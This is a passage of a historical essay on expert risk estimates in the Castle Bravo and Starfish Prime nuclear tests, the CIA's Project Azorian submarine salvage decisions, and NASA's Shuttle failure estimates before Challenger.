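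He was under pressure to go ahead. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry in August 1953, and some people in Washington thought the future of the free world might depend on Bravo. But waiting might not have brought much better weather. Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce wind charts on which 1 March was one of the two best days of the month. The last two days of February were somewhat better and the bomb was ready by then, but Clarkson's orders did not allow a test before March. The safer alternative was to move the islanders first, which the planners had set out to avoid.

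### Why the fallout reached the islands

Within five hours of the Castle Bravo detonation, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, and dangerous amounts kept falling for another 12 hours. The Americans evacuated the Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls, but about 665 island residents had already received too much radiation. A Japanese fishing vessel was also in the path of the cloud. Nielsen says that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that the fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed.

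Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted, but the task force's own staff found that the important high-level winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with the staff and blame the faulty fallout forecast on the model of the mushroom cloud.

Over the tropics, the stratosphere begins at about 60,000 feet. Fine dust above that height can stay there for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883, and this seemed to explain where Mike's debris had gone. The planners therefore treated Bravo's dangerous debris as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They then added safety margins to the rest of the calculation.

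| Quantity | Usual or expected value | Value the planners used | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of significant fallout | 6 hours | 12 hours | Dangerous fallout until about 17 hours after the explosion |
| Smallest particles considered | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres | Particles of up to 500 micrometres fell on Rongelap |
| Wind at 10,000 feet | Light and variable | 10 knots towards the islands | Low-level debris drifted east, then back to Bikini |
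| Width of the debris source | 15 miles | 15 miles | About 100 miles |

The planners had added no margin to the width of the fallout source. Bravo's cloud spread out on top of the lower atmosphere until it was about 100 miles across and covered roughly 44 times the area they had assumed. The particles also fell faster than the assumed 5,000 feet an hour, since debris that comes down from 60,000 feet in five hours must fall at 12,000 feet an hour or more.

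Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had warned in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from its top. At the assumed fall rate, such particles would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground, and by then they would be widely scattered and much less radioactive. The planners therefore treated his report as a matter of academic interest. Their wrong assumption about how fast particles fell kept them from questioning another, about where in the cloud fallout came from. They had been more careful about the wind requirements. When the task force's weather officer proposed relaxing these because the stratosphere would trap the debris, his superiors wanted definite proof of trapping and kept the requirements.

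Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have received fallout even if the yield had been close to the design figure. They cite Union, a test of about 7 megatons in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. But Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide after the same time and covered nearly three times the area. Union was also detonated on a barge, which put less coral into the air. The comparison makes some contamination likely at the lower yield, but it doesn't show how much less there would have been than Bravo caused. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a military body, so both had some institutional reason to defend the task force.

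Their defence is stronger against Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who claimed that scaling up the fallout from a small Nevada test would have shown that the islands were in danger. Naval scientists had done that months before Bravo, and their scaled-up pattern put the fallout well clear of the inhabited atolls. This makes the task force look less negligent, but it is also discouraging, because two methods had agreed and both were wrong.

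### Starfish Prime and the radiation belts

The Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles in natural radiation belts, which James Van Allen discovered with the first American satellites in 1958. Three nuclear explosions that year, the Argus tests, added short-lived artificial belts, according to Hess, who studied them. Starfish Prime was much larger than the Argus tests. The device had a yield of 1.4 megatons and exploded about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific (Stassinopoulos, 2015, *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*).

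Foreign critics warned that Starfish Prime would destroy the Earth's natural radiation belt. A group of American scientists dismissed the warning, including Van Allen, who was as well qualified as almost anyone to review the question. According to Time, they predicted that the explosion would have little effect on the natural belt and that any added radiation near the Earth would disappear in a few days.

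The explosion's radioactive fragments emitted energetic electrons as they decayed. Pieper (1962) describes how Earth's magnetic field trapped these electrons, which bounced between north and south while drifting eastwards until they encircled the planet. Satellites detected large numbers of them shortly after the explosion. The power systems of three satellites, Ariel, Transit 4B and TRAAC, deteriorated rapidly because the electrons damaged their solar cells, as Fischell explained in *Effect of the Artificial Radiation Belt on Solar Power Systems*. The Debrief reports that at least six satellites were disabled over the following months.

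The best-known satellite damaged was Telstar, the first to relay television pictures. It was launched the day after the test and had failed by 21 February 1963, according to the National Space Society. Starfish may not have caused all the damage, because the Soviet Union also exploded three nuclear devices at high altitude in 1962. Fischell could not say how much the later explosions added.

The critics were also wrong, because the natural belt survived and the test added electrons to it. But the scientists' forecast that the new belt would last a few days was the more serious mistake. Hess attributes the new belt's greater strength to Starfish's higher yield, and its longer life to the lower latitude at which it formed. The Argus tests were therefore a poor guide to how long it would last, much as Mike had been to Bravo's fallout.

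### Best estimates and bounding arguments

A best estimate uses the most likely value for each unknown, so one bad assumption can ruin the result. A bounding argument, like the one about atmospheric ignition, is less fragile because it uses the worst plausible values. The Bravo planners bounded the yield when protecting people from the blast, but relied on a best estimate of the cloud when forecasting fallout.

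To bound the fallout, Bravo's forecasters would have had to assume that coarse debris would fall from every part of the widest cloud they could imagine. Kunkle and Ristvet do a similar calculation with hindsight. They extend the predicted danger zone by roughly the extra radius of the real cloud, and the larger zone includes Rongelap and Rongerik. A comparable calculation for Starfish would have meant assuming that the trapped electrons stayed for months and estimating their effect on a solar panel. These calculations would have shown that nobody had established the safety of either test, while there was still time to move the islanders or redesign the test.

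The drawback of cancelling every test that fails a bounding argument is false alarms. Such a rule would have stopped the Mike test, for which modest precautions were enough. Before the test, oceanographers concluded that they could not rule out the explosion setting off an underwater landslide and a destructive tsunami. The task force went ahead, with precautions and plans to warn populated areas, and no tsunami came.

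The lithium reaction was the sort of surprise that Percy Bridgman had warned Bethe about in 1946. Nielsen, who raises Bravo in a talk about the risks of artificial superintelligence, is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. Unlike the 6-megaton estimate, the nitrogen calculation included margins for ignorance, so the two cases were less alike than this suggests. His worry is still reasonable, because a margin may not cover a reaction that nobody considered.

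A defender of the tests could reply that both errors were discovered quickly and that the world survived them. Within a week of Bravo, analysts had traced the fallout to the head of the cloud, and when the task force fired another large bomb in May, oceanographers mapped its fallout across the open sea. Scientists detected the Starfish belt almost at once and published on it within months. If nobody can calculate an effect reliably, a test may be the only way to learn about it, and requiring proof of safety first could prevent anyone from ever getting that proof.

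This is a good argument when the damage is limited and falls on those who chose the risk, but the Marshall Islanders had not chosen it. The harm stayed limited because of the physics of fallout and trapped electrons, which did not depend on how well the planners had forecast them. A similar mistake about ignition would have left nobody to correct it. We can't estimate how often such mistakes occur from Bravo and Starfish, because people remember these tests for their failed forecasts. Mike's yield, by contrast, was within 4% of its forecast. Bravo and Starfish do show that expert confidence was not enough to rule out a mistake.

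### National Security Action Memorandum 235

On 17 April 1963, nine months after Starfish Prime, President Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), on large-scale experiments that might harm the environment. It names neither test, but it gives atmospheric nuclear tests as an example, and the published copy comes from Kennedy's files on space activities. It set out a procedure for any agency planning an experiment that might have significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment:

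1. The head of the agency notifies the president's Special Assistant for Science and Technology early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment.
2. The agency submits a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects.
3. The Special Assistant weighs the need for the experiment against the possible harm, asks for more studies or starts an independent one if the information is inadequate, and makes a recommendation to the president.
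4. The president must approve in advance any experiment that may have significant or protracted adverse effects.

The procedure also applied to experiments that might only lead people at home or abroad to allege such effects, even if the agency was confident the allegations would be wrong. This was probably meant to prevent diplomatic embarrassment as much as physical harm, but it meant an agency could not avoid review by citing its own best estimate. The foreign protests alone would have made Starfish subject to review.

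Secrecy weakened the outside check. The Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, then McGeorge Bundy, decided case by case how to review experiments with major national security implications. Bravo and Starfish would both have gone to him. The public was to learn about an experiment only after its approval, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision, and only as far as security allowed. The government could consult the National Academy of Sciences or international bodies about effects beyond the United States, but it did not have to, and the sponsoring agency had a say in whether it should. The memorandum was classified Confidential.

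It also set no risk threshold and did not require a worst-case analysis. If it had been in force in 1962, the reviewers would very likely have consulted Van Allen and received the same forecast. It did add a second office that could ask for more work, and it made the president take responsibility for the decision.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) attributes the new restrictions on nuclear activity in space partly to the harm earlier tests had done. By the end of October there was also a memorandum, which the JFK Library lists as *NSAM 269, Procedure for Approval of Certain Nuclear Tests*.

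A 1977 presidential directive, PD/NSC-25, succeeded the broader procedure. It covered experiments with possible large-scale environmental effects and added the launch of nuclear systems into space. A later NASA safety procedure lists the directive, as amended in 1996, among its working references. The Trump administration's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) updated the launch rules, and SpaceRef reports that certain government missions still need the president's authorisation. Presidential approval thus became an established step for some space launches, but experiments cancelled or redesigned because of the 1963 memorandum are much harder to identify.

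## Project Azorian: the CIA's decision to raise a Soviet submarine, 1969–1975

Kennedy's 1963 memorandum required the president to approve some dangerous experiments in advance. Secret intelligence operations also went to the president for approval. One of them, Project Azorian, probably left the fullest public record of officials weighing costs against benefits in a classified engineering programme. Between 1969 and 1974 the CIA designed and built a ship to lift a sunken Soviet submarine off the floor of the Pacific. Nobody knew whether the lift was possible, or what the Soviet Union would do if it found out. In 2014 the State Department published about 200 pages of documents on the project, including minutes of meetings where officials argued over it.

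### A salvage without precedent

The submarine, K-129, sank in March 1968 with its whole crew, about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for two months without finding it, but the Americans located it within months. The wreck weighed about 2,000 tons and lay under some 16,500 feet of water. According to *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* (2012), by the CIA historian David Robarge, the deepest ship salvage until then had been from 245 feet. The only object known to have been recovered from a comparable depth was a satellite capsule weighing several hundred pounds.

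The submarine, K-129, was out of date. Bennett (2024), the historian who compiled the State Department's documents, explains in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* that the CIA wanted what was inside it, especially the cipher equipment. The Soviets had probably changed their codes as soon as the submarine went missing, but a working machine and its manuals might still have helped American codebreakers with other messages.

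The CIA formed a staff for the project in July 1969. By October 1970 its engineers and contractors had settled on a method. A specially built ship would lower a lifting device on three miles of pipe, secure the wreck and raise it into a hidden chamber in the hull. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the ship's owner, with deep-sea mining as the cover story.

At first the CIA put the chance of success at 10%. Bennett and *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton 2010) both take this figure from an internal CIA history, and neither explains how the CIA arrived at it. There were no earlier lifts to count, so the figure was more like the manufacturer's guess in Knight's example than an insurer's estimate based on past fires.

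### The approvals from 1970 to 1974

In August 1970 the United States Intelligence Board, a panel of senior officials that set priorities for the intelligence agencies, gave the recovery its "highest priority". Bennett says this moved Azorian from design into production. Richard Helms, who chaired the Board when it made this decision, was also director of the CIA, the agency that would carry out the project.

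By August 1971, huge cost overruns had nearly ended the project. Aid and colleagues report that only the potential intelligence gain saved it. In October the CIA received authority to proceed, and six weeks later shipbuilders in Pennsylvania laid the keel of the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*.

The most serious opposition came in 1972. President Nixon was improving relations with the Soviet Union, and the project's executive committee worried that by 1974, when the ship would be ready, the political climate might rule out the mission. In July it asked the 40 Committee, the White House group that oversaw covert operations, to review the project. Five senior defence officials recommended cancelling it: the deputy secretary of defence, the assistant secretary for intelligence, the Navy's top officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. They objected to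 the rising cost and the diplomatic risk, and they thought the intelligence was probably worth less than the CIA believed.

Their view of the intelligence deserves weight because the Navy and the DIA would have been among its main users. But the Navy had also proposed a rival plan to examine the wreck with a deep-sea submersible, so its chief was hardly neutral. Helms took his case to Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and on 11 December 1972 Nixon ordered the programme to continue.

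By the spring of 1974 the ship was nearly ready. Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet Submarine* describes a 3 June memorandum in which National Security Council staff told Kissinger that the project's managers estimated a better than 40% chance of success. According to Gizmodo, this was acceptable because estimates for risky and innovative projects seldom went above 50%. If managers of such projects rarely claim more than that, this estimate may reflect their habits as much as the engineering.

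The CIA director also argued that cancelling so late would look capricious to the contractors and make companies less willing to work with the agency. This harm was real, but it resulted from the project itself and would have been much smaller in 1970.

Nixon approved the mission on 7 June 1974, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents. His one condition was that the recovery not begin until he returned from a summit in Moscow. He left Moscow on 3 July, and the ship reached the site the next day.

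### Valuing the prize as if the mission would succeed

Before Nixon gave his approval, the Intelligence Board reassessed the submarine's value. William Colby was by then both director of the CIA and the Board's chairman. In May 1974 he told Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board (Colby)*, that nothing had happened since the previous assessment to reduce the target's "unique intelligence value". He added that the Board had "assumed a successful mission" in its evaluation.

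The committee that did the work was more explicit. It "did not address the technical or political feasibility" of Azorian, and it assumed that the CIA would have the equipment and documents in its possession, in good enough condition for detailed study. On that assumption it examined five categories:

- cipher machines and materials, of "very high value" and a major justification for the project;
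- nuclear warheads and their documents, "extremely valuable";
- the SS-N-5 missile, not the main Soviet threat but informative about newer missiles;
- navigation equipment, probably too unsophisticated to reveal much about newer systems, and missile fire-control equipment, of high value;
- sonar and other naval equipment, mostly of modest value because it was obsolete.

It was sensible to have intelligence analysts judge what a cipher machine was worth and engineers judge whether a claw would hold, since each group knew its own subject. The 40 Committee was the obvious place to combine their answers, and by June its chairman had an estimate of the chance of success, 40%. But the declassified assessment describes the value in words, as "very high value", so the two could not be multiplied to give an expected value.

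The assumption of success also obscured the possibility that a lift would bring up only part of the submarine. The mission's value would then depend on which part. The assessment ranked the equipment by importance, but it did not consider how much the mission would be worth if the most important items stayed on the seabed. It may also have misidentified the missile. The CIA web page *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* lists K-129's missiles as the SS-N-4, a different model. If that is right, one of the assessment's five categories described a missile that the submarine did not carry.

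### The lift and the dispute over a second attempt

The ship began to raise the wreck on 1 August 1974. When the claw had risen more than 6,700 feet, two of its arms snapped and nearly 100 feet of the submarine fell back. Robarge gives two causes. The seabed was harder than expected, so the crew had put an extra million pounds of weight on the system to drive the arms under the wreck. The steel in the arms was also brittle, especially in the cold of the deep ocean. A cold-water trial might have revealed the brittleness at far less expense than a full mission, but not the hardness of the seabed.

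Colby wrote in the French edition of his memoirs that the ship recovered only the front third of the submarine, and that the missiles, the codes and everything else the CIA had hoped to gain had gone to the bottom. The crew did bring up the bodies of six Soviet sailors and, according to a later Russian report, at least two nuclear torpedoes.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Colby told Gerald Ford in August about the loss, at Ford's first council meeting as president. In September Kissinger proposed a follow-up step, which is redacted in the published text. Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, assured Ford that it was "just to take pictures and see the situation". Kissinger said that the State Department disagreed and always had, and Ford said he would review the arguments before authorising a second mission.

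The State Department's objection soon became formal. Bruce Lowe, the Intelligence Board's executive secretary, recorded that in November the CIA, the DIA and the Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a report favouring a second mission. The State Department's member refused, calling the report "too optimistic and positive" and judging that a second mission was almost certainly worth much less than originally estimated. This was the only recorded dissent, but it identified a real weakness in the report, which described the expected overall gain as having "not changed measurably" even though the submarine had broken apart in the meantime.

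On 22 January 1975, the 40 Committee argued over whether to test the repaired equipment in deep water before the second mission, code-named Matador, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the meeting. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, wanted the test because it would check the system that had failed. Colby opposed it because the weather allowed work at the site only in summer, and a test would leave about two weeks. His worry was reasonable, since the planners of the first mission had allowed three to six weeks for the recovery.

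Clements replied that the CIA could correct any faults and then proceed with a better chance of success. But he also said that the project could not wait another year, because it could not be kept secret that long. If both men were right, a successful test would leave too little time for the lift, and an unsuccessful one would end the project. Kissinger thought the findings would be no help the following year, but he overlooked their value in deciding whether to stop. A bad result could have justified cancelling the mission, which would have spared the CIA a second failure in front of the Soviet navy.

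The officials then discussed the cost. Colby said $20 million had been spent on preparations, another $5 million would be spent that month, and finishing would take about $25 million more. Clements said he could not have justified $250 million for the expected gain, but they ought to go ahead because most of the money was already spent and only $25 million or $30 million was left to spend. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's representative, called the expense "simply not defensible". Kissinger supported the mission but asked Sisco for a short statement of his objections for the president to see.

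### What the prize had to be worth

William McAfee, who handled the project's papers at the State Department, said in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the CIA first presented Azorian as a $28 million research programme. He said the 40 Committee approved it "step by step" and the final cost was $300 million or $400 million. He thought officials would have questioned the project harder if they had seen that price at the start. McAfee was speaking more than 20 years later, and he took up his post only in 1972, after the first approvals, but his total is of the same order as Clements's $250 million. Later accounts put the cost at $500 million or even $800 million, and the CIA has kept its own figures on the overruns secret.

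If a mission either succeeds or brings back nothing, the prize must be worth at least the cost divided by the probability of success for the mission to break even.

| Cost considered | Prize needed at 10% | Prize needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million, as Clements said in 1975 | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| $350 million, the middle of McAfee's range | $3.5 billion | $700 million |
| $800 million, the highest later total | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |
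| $30 million, to finish the second attempt | $300 million | $60 million |

Using McAfee's costs, someone who valued the submarine's secrets at $1 billion should have refused the first attempt at a 10% chance of success and accepted it at 50%. The June 1974 estimate of 40% gives a break-even value of $875 million, so by then the same person would have accepted. But the estimate had risen while the CIA was spending the money, and officials in 1971 and 1972 could not have known that it would.

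William Hyland, another official at the January meeting, said that the government would not spend $60 million to recover the second mission's target, whose name the censors have removed. Colby answered that they were talking about only $30 million. But at even odds, spending $30 million makes sense only if the target is worth at least $60 million. Hyland may not have reached his figure this way, but it was the right one to compare with the target's value.

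Colby also hoped to sell the ship afterwards for $40 million or $50 million. A sale would have reduced the project's net cost, but it was no reason for a second mission, since the government could have sold the ship without one.

### Two readings of staged approval

Staged approval means authorising a project in steps and deciding at each one whether to continue. On a favourable reading, the 40 Committee used it to buy information. Suppose that spending the first $28 million would show whether a lift was feasible. Suppose also that there was a one-in-five chance of a good result, after which the lift would have a 50% chance of success, and that otherwise the idea would prove hopeless. The overall chance of success would then be 10%, matching the CIA's figure.

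Committing the full $350 million at the start would then require a prize worth $3.5 billion. But a committee that stops after a bad result spends the remaining $322 million only one time in five. Its average cost is 28 + 0.2 × 322, or about $92 million. The overall chance of success is still 10%, so the prize needs to be worth only about $920 million. Staging therefore reduces the required prize by nearly three-quarters, provided that the research can settle the question and the committee would actually stop.

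On the unfavourable reading, the commitment grew because each step looked small compared with what had come before. This can happen even if the later decisions are sound. Suppose the prize is worth $400 million and the chance of success is 50%, so an attempt is worth $200 million on average. A committee that knew the full cost of $350 million would refuse. But once $200 million has been spent, finishing costs only $150 million, so continuing is the right choice, even though the project as a whole still loses $150 million on average.

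Clements described almost exactly this position in January 1975. He compared the remaining cost with the remaining gain, which people often mistake for the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing a project because of the money already spent on it. Albert Hall, the assistant secretary of defence for intelligence, came closer to committing the fallacy. He said that he had opposed the operation at first but that "so much had been done" that he now favoured finishing the job. He may have meant only that little remained to pay. Clements's remark counts more against the original decision than against the second attempt, since he was saying that the government should not have bought the project at its full price.

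The favourable reading fits the early years better. A research programme was a cheap way to find out whether anyone could lift the wreck, and the estimated chance of success rose from 10% to more than 40%. The reviews of 1971 and 1972 were also real opportunities to stop. The reading is much less convincing after October 1971, when most of the spending went on a ship, because nobody could tell from a half-built ship whether the claw would hold. They could find that out only during the lift. Clements later called the first mission "an expensive R & D activity on the site".

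Stopping also became harder for reasons other than money. By 1974 the CIA worried that cancelling the project would hurt its reputation with contractors. After newspapers revealed the project in 1975, preparations for the second mission continued for weeks, partly because ending them abruptly would have confirmed the stories.

In the CIA's defense, any large machine needs most of its budget before anyone can try it, so the decision to start building was the last one at which the government could stop cheaply. Staging would have protected the government better if, at that point, the 40 Committee had demanded an estimate of the full cost to completion and named the findings that would make it stop the project.

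### The danger nobody put a number on

The worst possible outcome of Azorian for the United States was a confrontation with the Soviet Union. The ship was defenceless, and two Soviet naval vessels watched it for almost 14 days in July 1974. One of them carried a helicopter, so the mission director had crates stacked on the landing deck to prevent a boarding. He also had a team ready to defend the control room long enough to destroy sensitive material, but did not issue guns. According to Robarge, the historians Norman Polmar and Michael White claim that if the Soviets had tried to seize the ship, American submarines could only have sunk it, and that the men aboard did not know this. Robarge presents the plan as their assertion, without CIA confirmation.

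Officials had taken the danger of a naval clash seriously from 1972 onwards, and Nixon's condition about the Moscow summit was a practical way to reduce it. They estimated the chance of a technical failure at least twice, but nobody in these exchanges estimated the chance of a clash, which also affected whether the attempt was worthwhile. If officials had judged a clash to be as bad as losing $10 billion, each percentage point of probability would have added $100 million to the expected cost of trying. At even odds of a successful lift, each point would have raised the value the submarine needed to have to justify the attempt by $200 million. If a clash could have led towards nuclear war, no sum of money would describe the loss, and a very small probability might have outweighed everything else.

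Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of a Soviet reaction, since it depended on what a few men in Moscow would decide. Kissinger reasoned about their motives instead. In January 1975 he said he could understand the fear if the wreck lay in Murmansk harbour, but it was in the open Pacific, and the Soviets would react only if they wanted an incident. Sisco, however, expected them to "really explode".

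The *Los Angeles Times* published a first, garbled report on 7 February, the day after Ford approved preparations for the second mission, and other newspapers printed the full story in March. The Soviet government responded privately, asking about American intentions and the bodies. The CIA's explanation, which Gizmodo reproduces, was that a protest would have meant admitting that the Soviet navy had lost a submarine and could not find it. This supports Kissinger's view of Soviet motives, but only for a mission that was already over. A Soviet captain who understood what he was watching during a lift would have faced a different choice. According to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*, one Soviet naval officer warned that going back "would mean war". One officer's remark is not government policy, but it suggests how differently a second mission might have gone.

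The 40 Committee met again on 5 June 1975. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Carl Duckett presented the project's status and said that the tests had gone well and that there was "a very high probability of our success" from a technical standpoint. Clements said that the first attempt had been "rated a 50–50 probability of success" and that the odds were now much better. Kissinger replied that this was not the question, and that they had to look at what the Soviets would do.

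A Soviet tug had been at the site since 28 March. Duckett's high probability of success applied only if nobody disturbed the lift, much as the 1974 valuation applied only if the mission succeeded. If there was a 90% chance that the equipment would work and a 10% chance that the Soviets would leave the ship alone, the second mission would have had a 9% chance of success, slightly lower than the CIA's first estimate for Azorian.

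The committee could decide without such a figure because the tug made interference so likely. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Ford that another vessel could disable the recovery system by coming too close or bumping the ship. The committee had considered a postponement but thought the Soviets were unlikely to change their minds. Its members reached a "reluctant, but unanimous" conclusion that the risk was too great, and Ford approved the cancellation on 16 June. The final stage of approval therefore did stop the project, but the evidence for doing so came from newspapers and the Soviet navy.

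### What secrecy did to scrutiny

The CIA could not publish its plans without revealing them to the Soviets, so any review had to be secret. But the restrictions went much further than keeping the plans from Moscow. McAfee carried the papers by hand to the few State Department officials with clearance, waited while they read, and took them away. The documents never went through the department's normal staff, who might have checked the costs or technical claims.

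Edward Peck, who coordinated intelligence operations for the State Department until 1971, recalled that the CIA's proposals to the 40 Committee stated that his department had already approved them. He asked what purpose the meeting served "if the CIA submits our vote". After a long struggle he got the procedure changed, and he believed that people then looked harder at the CIA's proposals. He was speaking about covert proposals in general and does not say that the CIA did this with Azorian.

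Officials raised objections despite the project's secrecy. Five senior defence officials opposed it in 1972, and the State Department kept objecting for years. But in such a small circle, decision-makers can easily lose track of who objected. In September 1974 Kissinger told Ford that the State Department had always disagreed, yet in January 1975 he told the committee that he thought the original approval had been unanimous. He may have meant a particular vote. The day after the January meeting, he complained to Ford that the participants had been "making a record to protect themselves". They may well have been protecting themselves, but we can still learn from that record who objected and why.

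Secrecy probably did more harm to the search for alternatives. Aid and colleagues cite the journalists Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew, who argue that the government never properly examined the Navy's submersible plan. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, finds that plan more convincing than the CIA's claims for Azorian. He says the CIA "brought in the best people" from outside for the U-2 spy plane, which was also secret, but with Azorian "they only talked to themselves." That is too harsh, since Azorian used outside contractors and survived a hostile review. Still, the U-2 example suggests that outside experts can examine a secret project if they get clearance.

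The same secrecy makes the result hard to judge. In March 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, called the operation "a major American accomplishment", according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and the CIA's website counts it among the agency's greatest intelligence coups. But Robarge, the CIA's historian, agrees with Polmar and White that it failed in its primary mission. The CIA's internal history argues that any comparison of costs and benefits should include the new deep-ocean technology, with its "important future economic, political, and strategic potential". That potential was slow to appear, since the ship then spent 18 years laid up in a California bay. Bennett writes that historians still do not know exactly what the claw brought up. Nobody outside the government can therefore check whether even the recovered part was worth what the Intelligence Board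 had assumed.

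## The Space Shuttle: estimates of failure and the decision to launch Challenger

The CIA had no earlier salvage from which to estimate Azorian's chances. NASA knew far more about the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried American astronauts from 1981 to 2011. By January 1986 it had flown 24 times, and engineers had decades of records on other rockets. Yet people inside the programme disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a Shuttle. On 28 January the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers had advised against launching.

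### Probabilistic risk assessment and why NASA gave it up

A probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a system's parts, and the ways those failures can combine, to estimate how often the whole system will fail. NASA's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process* explains that analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. With data on the parts, they can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

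Suppose a joint has two rubber seals, a primary and a backup, and each fails once in 100 firings. Hot gas escapes only if both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens once in 100 × 100, or 10,000, firings. But suppose cold weather stiffens both seals, so that the backup fails half the time when the primary does. The joint then leaks once in 200 firings, 50 times as often, even though each seal still fails once in 100 firings. The hard part of such an estimate is knowing which failures share a cause. When a system needs both of its parts to work, as the Shuttle needed both its booster rockets, the risks add up. If each booster fails once in 100 flights, the chance of disaster is just under 2% per flight.

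During the Apollo programme, analysts used this method to estimate the chance of a successful Moon mission, and put it below 5%. NASA then abandoned such calculations, a decision Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) connect to the pessimistic results. Astronauts later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, which would have had a probability of about one in ten million if the chance of success had been 5%. NASA therefore had some reason to distrust the method, apart from the result being unwelcome. But the estimate may have been more accurate for the early design than for the spacecraft that flew, and a poor estimate can also be a reason to get better data. NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, went much further, saying "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

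### One in 100,000, one in 100, and the final record

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle near 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

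The booster rockets alone made that figure hard to believe. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors that engineers had since fixed, which lowered the failure rate to about 1 in 50. He thought special care might get it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and the Shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

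He found the same spread of opinion about the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. If one more serious failure was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, and each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, the chance of a serious failure was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and their managers at 1 in 100,000.

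The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The record therefore refutes the managers' estimate, but it is too short to confirm the engineers', because two losses would also be unremarkable if the average risk had been 1 in 200 or 1 in 30.

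The average also doesn't show how the risk changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to earlier states of the Shuttle. She found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the two accidents had revealed its main causes. It ended almost ten times lower than it began. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

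| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax, an early analysis that Benjamin and colleagues plot | 1 in 35 |
| Final record, 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| Retrospective estimate for the flights up to *Challenger* | About 1 in 10 |

If the retrospective figures are right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of 10,000. But the figures in the newspaper report imply that the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights. Either NASA had been lucky or the later model overstates the early danger. Analysts also built the model knowing what had destroyed both vehicles, so it is not an independent check on the record.

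Benjamin and colleagues think a proper assessment in 1986 would have shown about a fifth of the true risk, because nobody yet understood some of the causes of failure. They find a similar error for nuclear power. The first full assessment of American reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the world has had three in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. An estimate five times too low is a serious mistake when the safety target is tight, but it would still have been enough to show NASA's managers that their own figure was wrong by a factor of thousands.

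### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The boosters arrived at the launch site in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition, the pressure inside pushed the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

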